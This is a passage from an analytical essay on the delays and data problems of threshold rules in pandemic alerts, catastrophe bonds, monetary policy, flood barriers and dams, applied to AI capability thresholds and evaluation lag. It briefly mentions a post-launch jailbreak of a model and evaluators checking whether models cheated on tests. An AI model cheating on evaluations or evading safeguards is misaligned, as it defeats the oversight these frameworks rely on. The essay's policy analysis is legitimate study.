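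Small numbers are also noisier. Chance alone typically moves a count about 10% away from its expected value when that value is 100, and about 30% when it is ten. Infections that come in clusters add to the noise. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, a pilot study for Austin, Texas, warned that an outbreak in a high-contact group, such as nursing home residents, could trigger an unnecessary lockdown. A seven-day average smooths out some of the noise but adds to the lag. When infections double every five days, the average is about 31% below the latest day's figure, which makes it equivalent to a number almost three days old.

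### Austin's hospital admissions

Austin introduced a four-stage alert system in May 2020. In *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) explain how they used simulations to choose the system's triggers. They rejected case counts because these depend on how many people get tested. Deaths are more reliable but come roughly three weeks too late. New hospital admissions gave the clearest early signal, although few public dashboards showed them.

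They assumed that each stage cost ten times as much per day as the one below it, then used a computer to find the lowest-cost set of triggers that kept intensive-care patients within capacity in at least 95% of simulated years. For the year from October 2020, the recommended triggers were average daily admissions above 10 for the second stage, 20 for the third, and 120 for the fourth, which was a lockdown. Each stage had to last at least two weeks.

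Yang and colleagues ran four other rules through the same model for comparison:

| Rule | Median days in lockdown | Chance of running out of intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, four stages | 14 | 2.7% |
| Admissions, two stages | 65 | 1.7% |
| Admissions, four stages, set to protect total hospital beds | 0 | 20% |
| Share of intensive-care beds in use, adapted from France | 39 | 38% |
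| New cases per 100,000 people, from Harvard | 42 | 0% |

The Harvard rule never missed an alarm but imposed three times as much lockdown as the recommended rule. The French rule did worse on both counts. Intensive-care beds fill up after admissions rise, so by the time it triggered a lockdown, the outbreak was often too large for the hospitals and took longer to bring down. Using a better indicator reduced both missed alarms and unnecessary lockdown.

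The comparison favours the recommended rule because Yang and colleagues tuned it with the same model they used to score it. The French thresholds were designed for a different country, where they also depended on case numbers.

In October the hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity for Covid-19 patients from 331 beds to 200, because other patients needed beds and staff were short. The researchers recalculated and found that the two strictest stages should start earlier. To protect public trust, the city waited to announce the new triggers until admissions began to rise. It entered the strictest stage on December 23. The number of intensive-care patients peaked 20 days later, just below 200, so a trigger based on the old capacity would probably have been too late.

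By March 2021 Austin's county had reported 73 Covid-19 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 for Texas as a whole. Austin differs from the rest of Texas in many ways, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to the alert system. The city's mayor also co-wrote the study. The October revision is better evidence for the design. The triggers had been calculated from specific assumptions, so once the researchers knew that one of these had changed, they could quickly derive new triggers, which a committee that had picked round numbers could not have done.

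### Intensive-care beds in California, case counts in Germany

In August 2020, California began assigning its counties to four colour-coded tiers, based mainly on new cases and the share of tests that came back positive. At first, a county moved to a stricter tier only after two weeks of bad figures, but the state shortened this to one week in November. In December the state added a stay-at-home order for any region with less than 15% of its intensive-care capacity free. Southern California came under the order late on December 6. By December 17, the state's adjusted figure for free capacity there had reached zero. The order came too late for most of the people who entered intensive care in those 11 days, because they had caught the virus before it began.

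Germany wrote a case threshold into federal law with the "emergency brake", which parliament passed on April 21, 2021. The threshold was 100 new reported cases per 100,000 residents over seven days. If a district or town exceeded it for three days in a row, national restrictions took effect there two days later, according to the German Federal Government's *Nationwide emergency brake passed* (2021). These included a night-time curfew, limits on private gatherings and the closure of restaurants. Schools had to stop teaching in person above 165. Because of the waiting period, restrictions began at least four days after the figure first rose above 100, in addition to the delays in counting cases.

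In *Stellungnahme zu COVID-19-Eindämmungsmaßnahmen unter Berücksichtigung von epidemiologischen Parametern*, a statement to parliament, the Munich statisticians Küchenhoff and Günther (2021) criticised the choice of indicator. They pointed out that the latest figures were always too low because some results had not yet arrived, and that the shortfall varied by region. Over Christmas and Easter, fewer people saw a doctor, and case figures stopped tracking admissions to intensive care. Districts that tested whole schools found infections that others missed, so they could cross the threshold sooner just because they tested more. This also gives officials a reason to test less. The same number of cases led to far fewer deaths in the third wave than before, so the threshold of 100 no longer represented the same level of harm.

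They suggested leaving out the most recent day when calculating the seven-day figure, which would remove most of the bias but add another day's lag. They also suggested counting only people over 60, whose cases tracked severe illness more closely, or using hospital and intensive-care admissions. But nobody directly collected intensive-care admissions by region, and the authorities published them only for the whole country. Germany had based its rule on the local figure it had.

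New infections fell steeply after the brake took effect. Schuppert, Polotzek and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´*, found that the fall was similar in almost all the German states and included people aged 15 to 59, few of whom had yet been vaccinated. They concluded that the restrictions had a significant effect. However, growth had begun to slow about three weeks earlier, around Easter, when schools were on holiday, reporting had large gaps and some states had imposed strict rules. In Hamburg, which had introduced a curfew three weeks before the federal law, the law made no measurable difference. Because the law applied only above an incidence of 100, comparing districts just above and just below that number might have isolated its effect, but the study compared whole states.

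Wider studies of Germany's restrictions have the same difficulty. The official evaluation, *StopptCOVID Studie Daten Analyse und Ergebnisse*, acknowledged that officials had tightened and relaxed many measures at about the same time, so it could assess some of them only in combination. Müller, Padberg and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Inconsistency of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Intervention Effects*, reanalysed its data with nine statistical methods and got much wider margins of error. They could confidently link only a few measures, such as restrictions in public spaces, to changes in the virus's spread, and the size of even those effects was very uncertain. For some measures, overlap with others widened the margin of error at least tenfold.

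### England's negotiated tiers

England's three-tier system, introduced on October 14, 2020, had no numerical thresholds that automatically set an area's tier. According to *Tiered restrictions for COVID-19 in England*, the government placed each area in a tier after considering the level of infection, how fast it was rising, the ages of those affected and the capacity of local health services. Ministers also bargained with local leaders. Greater Manchester entered the top tier on October 23 after more than a week of argument, largely about financial support for affected people and businesses.

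The restrictions themselves were mostly too weak to shrink an outbreak. *Modelling the impact of the tier system on SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (Laydon, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) estimated how much each tier changed the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. This number averaged 1.3 just before the tiers began, and an outbreak shrinks only when it is below 1. Tier 1 had no detectable effect beyond existing trends. Tier 2 lowered the number by 6%, which would take it from 1.3 to 1.22. Tier 3 lowered it by 23%, which would take it to almost exactly 1. So infections would probably have kept growing even in an area that entered tier 2 in good time.

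These are associations, and Laydon and colleagues found that transmission had begun to fall in late September, before the tiers existed. Zhang, Owen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the impacts of tiered restrictions introduced in England*, tried to estimate the tiers' causal effect. They compared tier 3 areas with a group of tier 2 neighbourhoods, weighted so that it had the same past infection trends and a similar population. Over four weeks, tier 3 areas had 14% fewer infections than expected in October and 20% fewer when the tiers returned in December.

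The two studies agree less than these percentages suggest. Laydon and colleagues' figures imply that tier 3 reduced transmission by 18% compared with tier 2. This reduction compounds, so there would be 55% fewer new cases after four rounds of infection. Some of the gap is due to people who were already infected when the restrictions began, and 22% of the neighbourhoods in tier 2 in October later moved up to tier 3. But Zhang and colleagues' result still points to a smaller effect.

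By October 30, English hospitals had 8,822 patients with confirmed Covid-19, about half the April peak, according to *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths*. A national lockdown replaced the tiers on November 5. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, later wrote in evidence to the public inquiry that he had been "in despair" over the announcement of the tiers. openDemocracy's *Matt Hancock knew Covid tier system would not work* reported that Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, was furious that ministers had imposed measures they expected to fail.

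The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, reached a similar view in November 2025. Its *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* found that the tiers were unlikely to be effective and that a short lockdown in September or early October might have prevented the one in November. It also found that imposing the first national lockdown a week earlier, in March 2020, would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. In terms of the formula, the week's delay allowed almost one more doubling. The estimate comes from modelling and depends on how people would have behaved, but the delay was harmful under any plausible assumptions.

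A fixed threshold would have avoided the bargaining over Greater Manchester, but it would not have made England's tier 2 restrictions any stronger. Case-by-case judgment can also be quick. Hallett credited Scotland with acting swiftly on local outbreaks that autumn and so avoiding a nationwide lockdown. Italy relied more on numbers, combining 21 indicators to set each region's tier. According to *Is a tiered restrictions system an effective intervention for COVID-19 control?*, the reproduction number there fell below 1 in every tier. But Italy's restrictions also differed from England's, so this does not show that the numerical approach was the reason.

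### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

A rule can itself be the main source of delay. After the 2014 Ebola epidemic, when money for West Africa had come slowly, the World Bank set up a fund to get cash to poor countries early in an outbreak. Part of the money came from bonds sold to investors in 2017. The investors earned interest, which donor countries helped to pay, and would lose some or all of their capital if an outbreak met certain conditions. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

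- at least 250 cases, of which laboratories had confirmed more than 20%
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak
- exponential growth of cases in the eligible countries, as calculated by an independent firm

The Bank dated the outbreak from December 31, 2019, according to Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid 19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond*. The insurance news site Artemis reported that cases and deaths had far exceeded the required levels and that the 12 weeks ended on March 23. Only the growth condition remained. China, one of the eligible countries, had brought its outbreak under control in February. DBRS Morningstar's *Growth Rate of Eligible Coronavirus Cases Is the Last Hurdle* explained that China's flat numbers lowered the calculated growth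 rate even though the virus was spreading elsewhere. On April 9 the independent firm ruled that the condition was still not met. The worldwide death toll had passed 100,000 by then or within days, as Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic* reported.

Checking the growth condition was also slow. The firm needed two successive weeks of figures and published its result three days later, so it did not confirm growth that began on March 31 until its April 16 report. The fund allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries on April 27, almost 17 weeks after the outbreak's official start, and finished transferring the money by September 30.

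The World Bank's defence is that the countries the fund was meant to help had only 4,653 reported cases when the bonds paid out, 0.62% of the world total. That is a fair point about reported cases, but the poorest countries were doing little testing. Money for preparation is also most useful before an outbreak arrives, and the fund's rules did not allow it to pay for that.

Each condition was a reasonable protection against a false alarm, which would have cost the investors money. But an outbreak had to meet all of them, so the bonds couldn't pay out until the slowest was met. The same fund had a smaller cash window, from which a committee could release money at its discretion. The window paid out $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019, and the money moved within days of approval. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype,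 not the end* blamed complex conditions for the bonds' failure to pay out for Ebola in 2019 and their late payment for Covid-19, but defended the general method, citing earthquake bonds in Mexico and Peru. An earthquake's strength is known almost at once, however, while an outbreak can keep growing as its size is being calculated.

### Figures that change after the decision

Some figures arrive on time but turn out to be wrong, such as the estimates of output used in Taylor's interest-rate formula. As an invented example, suppose inflation is 6% and officials believe output is 7% below normal. The formula gives an interest rate of 6.5%. If later figures show that output was only 1% below normal, the rate should have been 9.5%.

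In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, Orphanides (2001) applied Taylor's formula to the data that US policymakers had at the time. The recommended interest rates differed considerably from those calculated with revised data. He noted in a 1998 version of the paper that the recommendations still changed substantially a year after the quarter in question. Historians who use revised figures may therefore accuse a central bank of ignoring a rule that it lacked the data to follow.

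He then applied this to the high US inflation of the 1970s, which many economists thought Taylor's rule would have prevented. *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2002) found that applying the rule to the figures published at the time would have given interest rates close to those the Federal Reserve set. Officials greatly overestimated how much the economy could produce, and following the rule exactly would have repeated their mistake.

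Some rules hold up despite bad data. Teryoshin (2023), in *Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy*, also used only the data available at the time and compared several formulas with actual interest rates in nine countries. Economies were more stable when policy was closer to a rule, mainly because inflation was steadier. Later data revisions can't explain this result, but calm economies may have made it easier for policy to stay close to a rule.

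AI measurements change too. In February 2026 METR published a time horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time) of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that METR now lists it at about 12 hours, after correcting a mistake in its method on March 3. A rule with a 13-hour threshold would have required safeguards in February, and the March correction would have shown that the model had never crossed it.

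### Slow tests and fast models

A virus keeps spreading while officials wait for data, but a trained AI model can sit on a company's servers without getting more dangerous. If the developer keeps it there until every test is complete, a slow test costs money but causes no overshoot. The lag matters when the company uses or releases the model before the results arrive, or builds a stronger one in the meantime, and leading developers do both.

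The formula also requires the doubling time of time horizons. According to Metavert, METR's estimate as of October 2026 was about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. The table shows how much time horizons would grow during different lags.

| Lag | Example | Growth at 129 days | Range for 158 to 104 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | A METR time-horizon test | 1.08-fold | 1.06 to 1.10 |
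| 113 days | METR's review of Anthropic's research threshold | 1.8-fold | 1.6 to 2.1 |
| 6 months | Longest planned gap between Anthropic's Risk Reports | 2.7-fold | 2.2 to 3.4 |
| 1 year | A long laboratory study | 7-fold | 5 to 11 |

A year's delay in AI therefore allows about as much growth as a two-week delay did in a fast-moving outbreak. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the current pace at tenfold a year, which is within the range. METR's older trend was 3.3-fold a year.

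Even the quickest of these tests takes longer than its computing time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that about 1,000 test runs should take around a day. In practice, software breaks, tasks need fixing, and people have to check whether the model cheated, so the process usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR doesn't have the staff to test every model, and it sometimes publishes results well after a release.

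The second row of the table is based on a real case, METR's review of November 5, which described the position on July 15, partly because the Risk Report it examined covered events only up to that date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarked that a month's gap between the cut-off and publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. If the next report follows three to six months later, the newest public information can be four to seven months old, long enough for time horizons to grow two- to threefold. A threshold for the pace of progress has a further delay, like the growth condition in the pandemic bonds, because calculating a rate requires at least two measurements some time apart.

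A developer could compensate for the delay by lowering its threshold. Suppose it believes that models become dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours and that its whole process takes six months. It should then act at about 38 hours, or between 30 and 45 given the uncertainty in the doubling time. This would mean imposing safeguards on many models that are still harmless. METR also warns that its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, so the developer would have trouble telling when a model had reached the lower threshold.

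The arithmetic also doesn't measure harm directly. In an outbreak, twice as many infections mean roughly twice as many patients. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, so a doubling on one scale may be a small or a very large step in what a model can do. Progress also isn't always smooth. The title of *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a sudden jump, while Anthropic found that its later Claude Opus 4.7 was back on the earlier trend. When a new model makes such a jump, a buffer based on the average pace can be too small even if the test takes only a day.

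Laboratory studies of biological risk have the longest delays. More powerful models are available by the time one ends, as Anthropic found with the trial it supported. The results are still useful if they show that the older model gave novices dangerous help, because a stronger successor probably can too, unless its safeguards prevent it. A finding that the older model gave no such help provides little assurance about the newer one.

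People discover some of a model's abilities only after release, when it has far more users than it had testers. Users may find better ways to phrase requests, or connect the model to tools the testers didn't have. The US government learned of the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak within three days of the launch. Anthropic could still switch the model off because it ran on servers the company controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do this, since other people already have copies.

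## Acting on forecasts: dams, flood barriers and their operators

Acting on a prediction instead of a measurement can make up for a slow response. The Maeslant barrier, which protects Rotterdam from the sea, takes about five hours to close, from the request to stop shipping until its gates rest on the riverbed. An operator who waited for dangerously high water would close it too late. Mooyaart (2025), in *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance*, knows of only one storm surge barrier that closes on measured water levels, Ramspol in the Netherlands. All the others rely mainly on forecasts. Starting earlier leaves less time for the growth in the overshoot formula, but a forecast can be wrong, so the rule must also specify how likely the danger has to be before anyone acts.

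### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would avoid, and p the forecast probability of the harmful event. Acting costs C whether or not the event happens. Doing nothing costs L with probability p, which is p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

p > C / L

This is equivalent to the earlier formula for false and missed alarms, F / (F + M). A false alarm wastes C, and a missed alarm costs L − C more than acting would have. Substituting C for F and L − C for M gives C / L.

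Suppose closing a barrier costs 2 million euros in delayed shipping and prevents 100 million euros of damage if the water would otherwise have risen above 3.5 metres. The operator should close it whenever the chance of the water rising that high is above 2%. The forecast level that corresponds to a 2% chance depends on how accurate forecasts are. The table assumes that forecast errors follow a bell curve and that forecasts are too high as often as they are too low.

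| Typical forecast error (standard deviation) | Chance of passing 3.5 m when the forecast is 3.0 m | Forecast at which to close |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | Below 0.001% | 3.29 m |
| 20 cm | 0.6% | 3.09 m |
| 40 cm | 11% | 2.68 m |

When forecasts are poor, the operator has to close the barrier at a much lower predicted water level and will close it needlessly more often. Forecasts are usually less accurate further ahead, so an operator who needs more warning will have more false alarms.

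The effect reverses when acting costs more than half of what it saves. If closing cost 80 million euros, the operator should wait until the chance of damage reached 80%, and a larger forecast error would raise the closing level instead of lowering it. This may explain some disagreements about AI. Two people can agree that forecasts of AI danger are poor and that a developer should therefore add cheap safeguards early, but disagree about halting development because only one thinks a halt would cost more than half of the loss it would prevent.

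### The Maeslant barrier

The barrier has two floating gates, each 210 metres wide, which normally sit in docks on either bank of the shipping channel. To close it, a computer system known by its Dutch initials, BOS, floats the gates out and fills them with water until they sink. The decision to close is also automated. BOS predicts the water level and closes the barrier if the forecast exceeds 3.00 metres above the Dutch reference level at Rotterdam, or 2.90 metres at Dordrecht, further inland.

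According to Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans (1999), in *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods*, the designers took the decision away from people because the barrier had to be as reliable as a dike. The chance that a person would fail at a task as complex as deciding when to close it, and then closing it, was estimated at one in 1,000. The software was allowed to fail in fewer than one in 10,000 requests to close the barrier and fewer than one in 100,000 requests to open it. The limit for opening is stricter because the Rhine keeps flowing, so if the gates stayed shut, river water would build up behind them and could destroy the barrier.

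The early estimates of reliability were far too optimistic. Mooyaart recounts that the contractor had designed the whole barrier to fail at most once in 1,000 closures, but a new analysis in 2003 put the figure at about one in ten. The first analysis had used a single failure probability for all the software, while the second estimated one for each task. The first had also assumed a high-quality safety organisation that Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch public works agency that runs the barrier, had not set up. The agency decided it could not reach the original target and relaxed it to one in 100, which meant raising 6 to 12 kilometres of dikes. To meet even this limit, it brought staff back into the process with a formal role in repairing faults during a closure, although the computer still decided when to close the barrier.

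Staff test the barrier every month and carry out a trial closure every year. Adviescollege ICT-toetsing, an official Dutch reviewer of computing projects, looked at 12 years of records for the Maeslant barrier and its smaller neighbour, the Hartel barrier. Its *Definitief BIT-advies project BEST2DO* (2023) reports about 2,100 incidents, none caused by faults in the software under review, which moves the gates and is separate from BOS. However, the reviewers could get only a small part of the log files.

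The barrier first closed in 2007, but it did not close automatically at its normal level until storm Pia, on December 21, 2023. Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues (2024), in *Stormvloedrapport SR101*, give the timeline:

- **About 01:00:** BOS pages the operating team and gives 20:10 as the expected closing time.
- **About 03:00:** The team is complete at the barrier.
- **12:10:** The port receives a first warning.
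- **16:30:** The port receives a request to stop shipping.
- **20:10:** The gates float out, at the time BOS calculated 19 hours earlier.
- **About 21:30:** Both gates rest on the riverbed.
- **About 05:00 the next day:** Ships can pass again.

The team's job was to watch BOS and step in if it failed or seemed about to make a wrong decision, and it did neither. The case was borderline, because the national forecasters' own prediction for Rotterdam that morning was 3.00 metres, exactly the closing level. The closed barrier kept the water there to 2.44 metres, so nobody could measure whether it would have gone above 3.00. On the seaward side, at Hook of Holland, the forecast was 3.10 metres and the water reached 3.13. Forecasts were less accurate further north, and the one for Delfzijl was 58 centimetres too high.

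Automation worked less well the month before at IJmuiden, further up the coast, where sluice gates dropped out of automatic control while open. NL Times (2024) reported that staff took almost two hours to notice that the canal was about 20 centimetres too high and that the gates responded only to manual control. They blamed the high water on a storm rather than the gates until an employee of a regional water board pointed out the cause. A technician closed the gates by hand at 7:24 a.m. During Pia, by contrast, the Maeslant team had been in place for 17 hours before the barrier's gates moved, specifically to look for faults.

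### Flood aid in Bangladesh

In 2020 the United Nations used a forecast to release money to poor households along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. It had agreed in advance on the trigger, the plan and the source of the funds. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger with two steps. The first required a forecast, ten days ahead, that the river was more than 50% likely to exceed 100,000 cubic metres per second for three days, a flow expected about once in five years. That forecast came on July 4 and started only the preparations, such as telephoning households to check their details. The second step used a five-day forecast of the water level at the same gauge. When the forecast level passed the trigger on July 11, the World Food Programme was committed to paying.

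The first payments went out three days later, and 23,434 households eventually received 4,500 taka each, enough for about two weeks of food. On average the money arrived seven days before the flood peaked locally. In the previous severe flood, in 2019, aid from the same UN fund had arrived 100 days after the peak.

Pople and colleagues surveyed 9,038 households about three months later. In those on the payment list, children were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before, and respondents rated their satisfaction with life 18.7% higher. These households had also done more to prepare, such as moving people and animals to safety, and had lost fewer possessions. In a second, smaller survey, households on the list were 62% less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the team's 2021 working paper, *Anticipatory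 Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, had reported it as 36%.

The researchers could not assign the money at random, so they compared recipients with households on the same lists that were not paid because they had no working account with the programme's only mobile-payment company. The two groups were similar in most respects, but the recipients had slightly more schooling, and nobody had surveyed either group before the flood. Because the main comparison is between early money and no money, it shows that the payments helped before ordinary aid would have arrived, but not how much better they were than the same sum paid later.

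Splitting the trigger in two follows from the cost-loss rule. Telephone calls cost little, so they can reasonably start on an uncertain ten-day forecast, while spending the money should wait for a better one. A false alarm would not have wasted all of the money, since very poor families would still have received it. This favours paying at a fairly low probability, although a fund that pays out too readily may have nothing left for the next flood.

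### Lake Mendocino

Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in northern California, stores water for dry months and catches floodwater in wet ones. Its 1959 operating manual divides the lake's capacity between these two uses according to the time of year. According to CW3E, a research centre at the University of California San Diego, the lake holds 122,400 acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). Operators had to keep up to 54,000 acre-feet empty for floods in winter, and 11,400 in summer. If a winter storm filled part of the flood space, they had to release the water, even if the forecast was dry and the region faced a drought.

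The new method uses a set of forecasts, each a plausible version of the coming weather. A computer works out how full the lake would get under each forecast, and uses the results to estimate the risk that the lake will pass a critical level. The operators release water if that risk is above a set tolerance, and otherwise may keep it. Researchers tested the method on 26 years of past conditions, and the US Army Corps of Engineers, which controls the dam during floods, then approved a temporary departure from the manual.

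The first real trial came in the winter of 2019–2020, when the area received about 38% of its average rain and snow. Jasperse (2022) reports that the lake ended up with 19% more water than it would have had under standard operation. ERDC's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, a guide from the Army Corps' research centre, puts the gain at about 20%, enough to supply some 22,000 homes for a year. Although a dry winter is a good test of whether the method saves water, it is a poor test of flood safety, and the evidence for that comes mostly from the simulations.

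The Corps kept two safeguards. Russian River Flood Control's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* explains that the extra water may take up at most 11,650 acre-feet of the flood space, about a fifth of the winter maximum, and that the Corps' operators keep full authority over releases. If a forecast is wrong, the extra water therefore takes up only part of the flood space. Caution reduces the gain, however. In Jasperse's comparison, the recommended hybrid gained 20%, while the option that relied most fully on forecasts gained 27%. PreventionWeb's *New report confirms benefits of forecast-informed reservoir operations at Lake Mendocino* adds that the planners compared four options with the existing rules on 16 measures and estimated benefits of $9.4 million a year. According to ERDC, the manual now includes forecasts.

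### Wivenhoe Dam

The engineers at Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane in Australia, also had a manual with numerical levels and a computer model that used forecasts, but they chose the releases themselves. In January 2011 they released large amounts of water while the rivers below the dam were in flood, and the combined flow flooded much of Brisbane and nearby Ipswich.

The lake counted as full for water supply at 67.0 metres, with about as much space again above that for floods. Ford and Gardner (2021), in *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision*, set out the manual's four strategies:

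| Strategy | Predicted lake level | Predicted river flow below the dam | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Above 67.25 m | No condition | Keep rural bridges open |
| W2 | Above 68.5 m | Within set limits | Shift from protecting bridges to protecting the city |
| W3 | Above 68.5 m | Above a set limit | Keep the flow near Brisbane under 4,000 m³ per second |
| W4 | Above 74 m | No condition | Protect the dam itself |

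The manual also prohibited opening the gates for flood control before the lake reached 67.25 metres. So it relied on a measurement for the first release and on predictions after that.

On January 2 the engineers closed the gates with the lake at 67.1 metres and no more than 10 millimetres of rain forecast over four days. A day later the forecast was up to 150 millimetres over three days, but the gates stayed shut because the lake was still below 67.25 metres. The lake had passed that level by the morning of January 6, but the engineers put off releasing water until the afternoon of January 7, partly to keep a bridge open while a tributary was high. On January 9 the forecast for the next 24 hours was 40 to 60 millimetres, and more than 140 fell. That night, their model predicted a lake level of 75.11 metres, well into W4 and close to the 75.7 metres at which the first emergency spillway was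 designed to give way.

Early on January 10, a city official warned the engineers that flood damage would begin at a river flow of 3,500 cubic metres per second, not the 4,000 in the manual, and they stopped opening the gates further for about five hours. By the evening of January 11, they were releasing 7,464 cubic metres per second to protect the dam. The river peaked near Brisbane at about 10,700. Different releases could have reduced the flooding in Brisbane but not prevented it. Modelling for the later court case put the peak at about 5,800 if the dam had released nothing, and at about 8,300 under the best plan the plaintiffs' experts could devise from what the engineers knew.

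#### What "predicted" meant

In 2012 a state commission of inquiry criticised how the engineers had applied the manual, and flood victims then sued. The engineers worked for Seqwater (which owned the dam), SunWater (which provided flood management) and the state of Queensland. In 2019 the Supreme Court of New South Wales held all three liable in *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority*. The judge found that the manual required the engineers to use rainfall forecasts to choose a strategy and guide releases, and that it ranked the city above the bridges. He concluded that they had not properly used the forecasts or followed that ranking, and he blamed "systemic failures" in applying a manual they had written themselves, not the pressure of the emergency.

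Much of the case depended on how to calculate a predicted lake level. The judge thought that the engineers should have assumed no releases from the dam, which gives a higher level and so a more protective strategy. On January 6, they had calculated that the lake would peak at 68.51 metres without releases, a centimetre above the level for W2 or W3. The New South Wales Court of Appeal decided in 2021 that the manual meant the level the engineers expected after allowing for their own releases. On that reading, it found no breach in the releases of January 6 to 10. The court did not hold that engineers could ignore forecasts, and according to Maurice Blackburn, the victims' law firm, it rejected Seqwater's ground of appeal about forecasts.

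The strategies, as Ford and Gardner set them out, depended on whether the engineers predicted that the lake would pass a given level, but they also did not specify how probable that had to be. The trigger in Bangladesh required a probability of more than 50%. At Wivenhoe, acting early would mainly have closed bridges and lost drinking water, while waiting risked flooding a city. The cost-loss rule would probably have called for larger releases at a fairly low probability, which is close to what the trial judge thought. But the manual ranked its aims without specifying how much risk to a higher one justified giving up a lower one, so each engineer had to decide.

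### What a manual does to liability

A court can compare an operator's conduct with a written manual. Both sides in the Wivenhoe case accepted that the manual governed what the engineers should have done. The manual protected the engineers for January 3 to 5, when heavy rain was forecast and the gates stayed shut. The appeal judges saw no fault in leaving the flood centre closed on those days, because its staff could not have released any floodwater until the lake reached 67.25 metres. An engineer who had opened the gates earlier might have reduced the flood, but would have had to defend breaking the manual if the rain had not come. An operator who worries about being sued therefore has a reason to follow the rule even when departing from it looks wiser.

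An operator's freedom to depart from a manual also depends on the legal standard. The trial judge asked whether the engineers had acted as reasonably competent flood engineers would. The appeal court applied section 36 of Queensland's Civil Liability Act, which protects a public authority unless its conduct was so unreasonable that no such authority could properly think it reasonable. *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)*, by the state government's lawyers at Crown Law, notes that the section gives authorities more scope to defend negligence claims.

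The trial and appeal judges disagreed about the five-hour pause on January 10. The trial judge thought it unreasonable to stop opening the gates because a city official had called. The appeal judges thought an authority could properly act on his warning, and called the manual's figure of 4,000 "scarcely precise". What the team's three employers owed depended partly on whether they kept contesting the case. Seqwater did, and ended up owing nothing. SunWater and the state had settled before the appeal, for 440 million Australian dollars according to Green Career's *Court rejects dam appeal*.

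AI developers write their own safety frameworks, as the Wivenhoe engineers wrote their own manual. If a framework sets a clear capability threshold and the company ignores it, someone harmed by the model can cite the framework against the company. A company that can show it followed a precise framework has a better defence, though not a complete one, since a court could decide that the company was careless in writing the framework. Vague wording weakens both arguments, so the risk of being sued, like California's fines, gives company lawyers a reason to avoid firm numbers. A private developer could not normally rely on a lenient standard like section 36, which exists for public authorities, but a government agency that cleared a model for release might, where the law has a similar provision.

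### Could a computer make the decision for AI?

The Maeslant barrier's operators can leave the decision to close it to a computer because people understand tides and storms well. The tide is known years ahead, and forecasters can compare every storm forecast with the water level that follows. If they forecast a 10% chance of high water on 100 occasions, they can check whether it came on about ten of them. Probabilities that pass this check can be used in the cost-loss rule. AI developers can check forecasts of their next model's test scores in much the same way, but they can't check a 2% chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic declared its research threshold met because of what it expected from future models, and two careful people could have disagreed about that forecast with neither able to prove the other wrong.

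An AI developer can easily test some safety measures often, for example by rehearsing how to cut off access to a model or paying people to attack its safeguards every week. The early estimate of the Maeslant barrier's reliability was too optimistic by a factor of 100, and an estimate for an untested AI safety plan could be just as far off. But a company can hardly rehearse a long halt to development, with customers leaving and investors complaining.

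The barrier also has one owner, Rijkswaterstaat, which runs the gates, issues the national water forecasts and can have shipping stopped. No competitor leaves a second channel open beside the barrier. At Wivenhoe, the flood engineers worked for three employers, and a city official with no authority over the dam could still change what they did. An AI company has full control over a model on its own servers, so it could automate a decision about that model, but it doesn't have that control over its rivals. A trigger for the whole industry would need a government or treaty body in the role of Rijkswaterstaat.

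Finally, closing the barrier is easy to undo. The gates blocked the channel for about nine hours, and if the forecast had been wrong, the port would have lost one night's traffic. A company can likewise restore access to an AI model after cutting it off, as Anthropic did in July 2026. But no one can undo the publication of a model's weights, and a developer that halts for a year may never regain its position. Even a short interruption can do harm if hospitals or security teams depend on the model, just as a closed barrier can do harm by holding back the Rhine.

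These conditions best fit a narrow automatic rule, under which a company's monitoring system suspends one model, or one user's access to it, when it detects a specified pattern of misuse. The company would see the results often enough to learn the system's error rate, and staff could reverse a mistake within hours. A rule that automatically stopped the training of all advanced models would meet almost none of the conditions. Its supporters would have to argue that the possible loss is so large that even a badly calibrated forecast justifies the halt.

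## How indicators are manipulated

Many thresholds apply to people who would be worse off if the indicator crossed them, and who can influence the indicator or the report of it. These people have a reason to change the number without changing the danger. The Maeslant barrier's threshold doesn't create this incentive, because nobody in Rotterdam gains by keeping the forecast water level just below the 3.00 metres at which the barrier closes.

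### Goodhart's law

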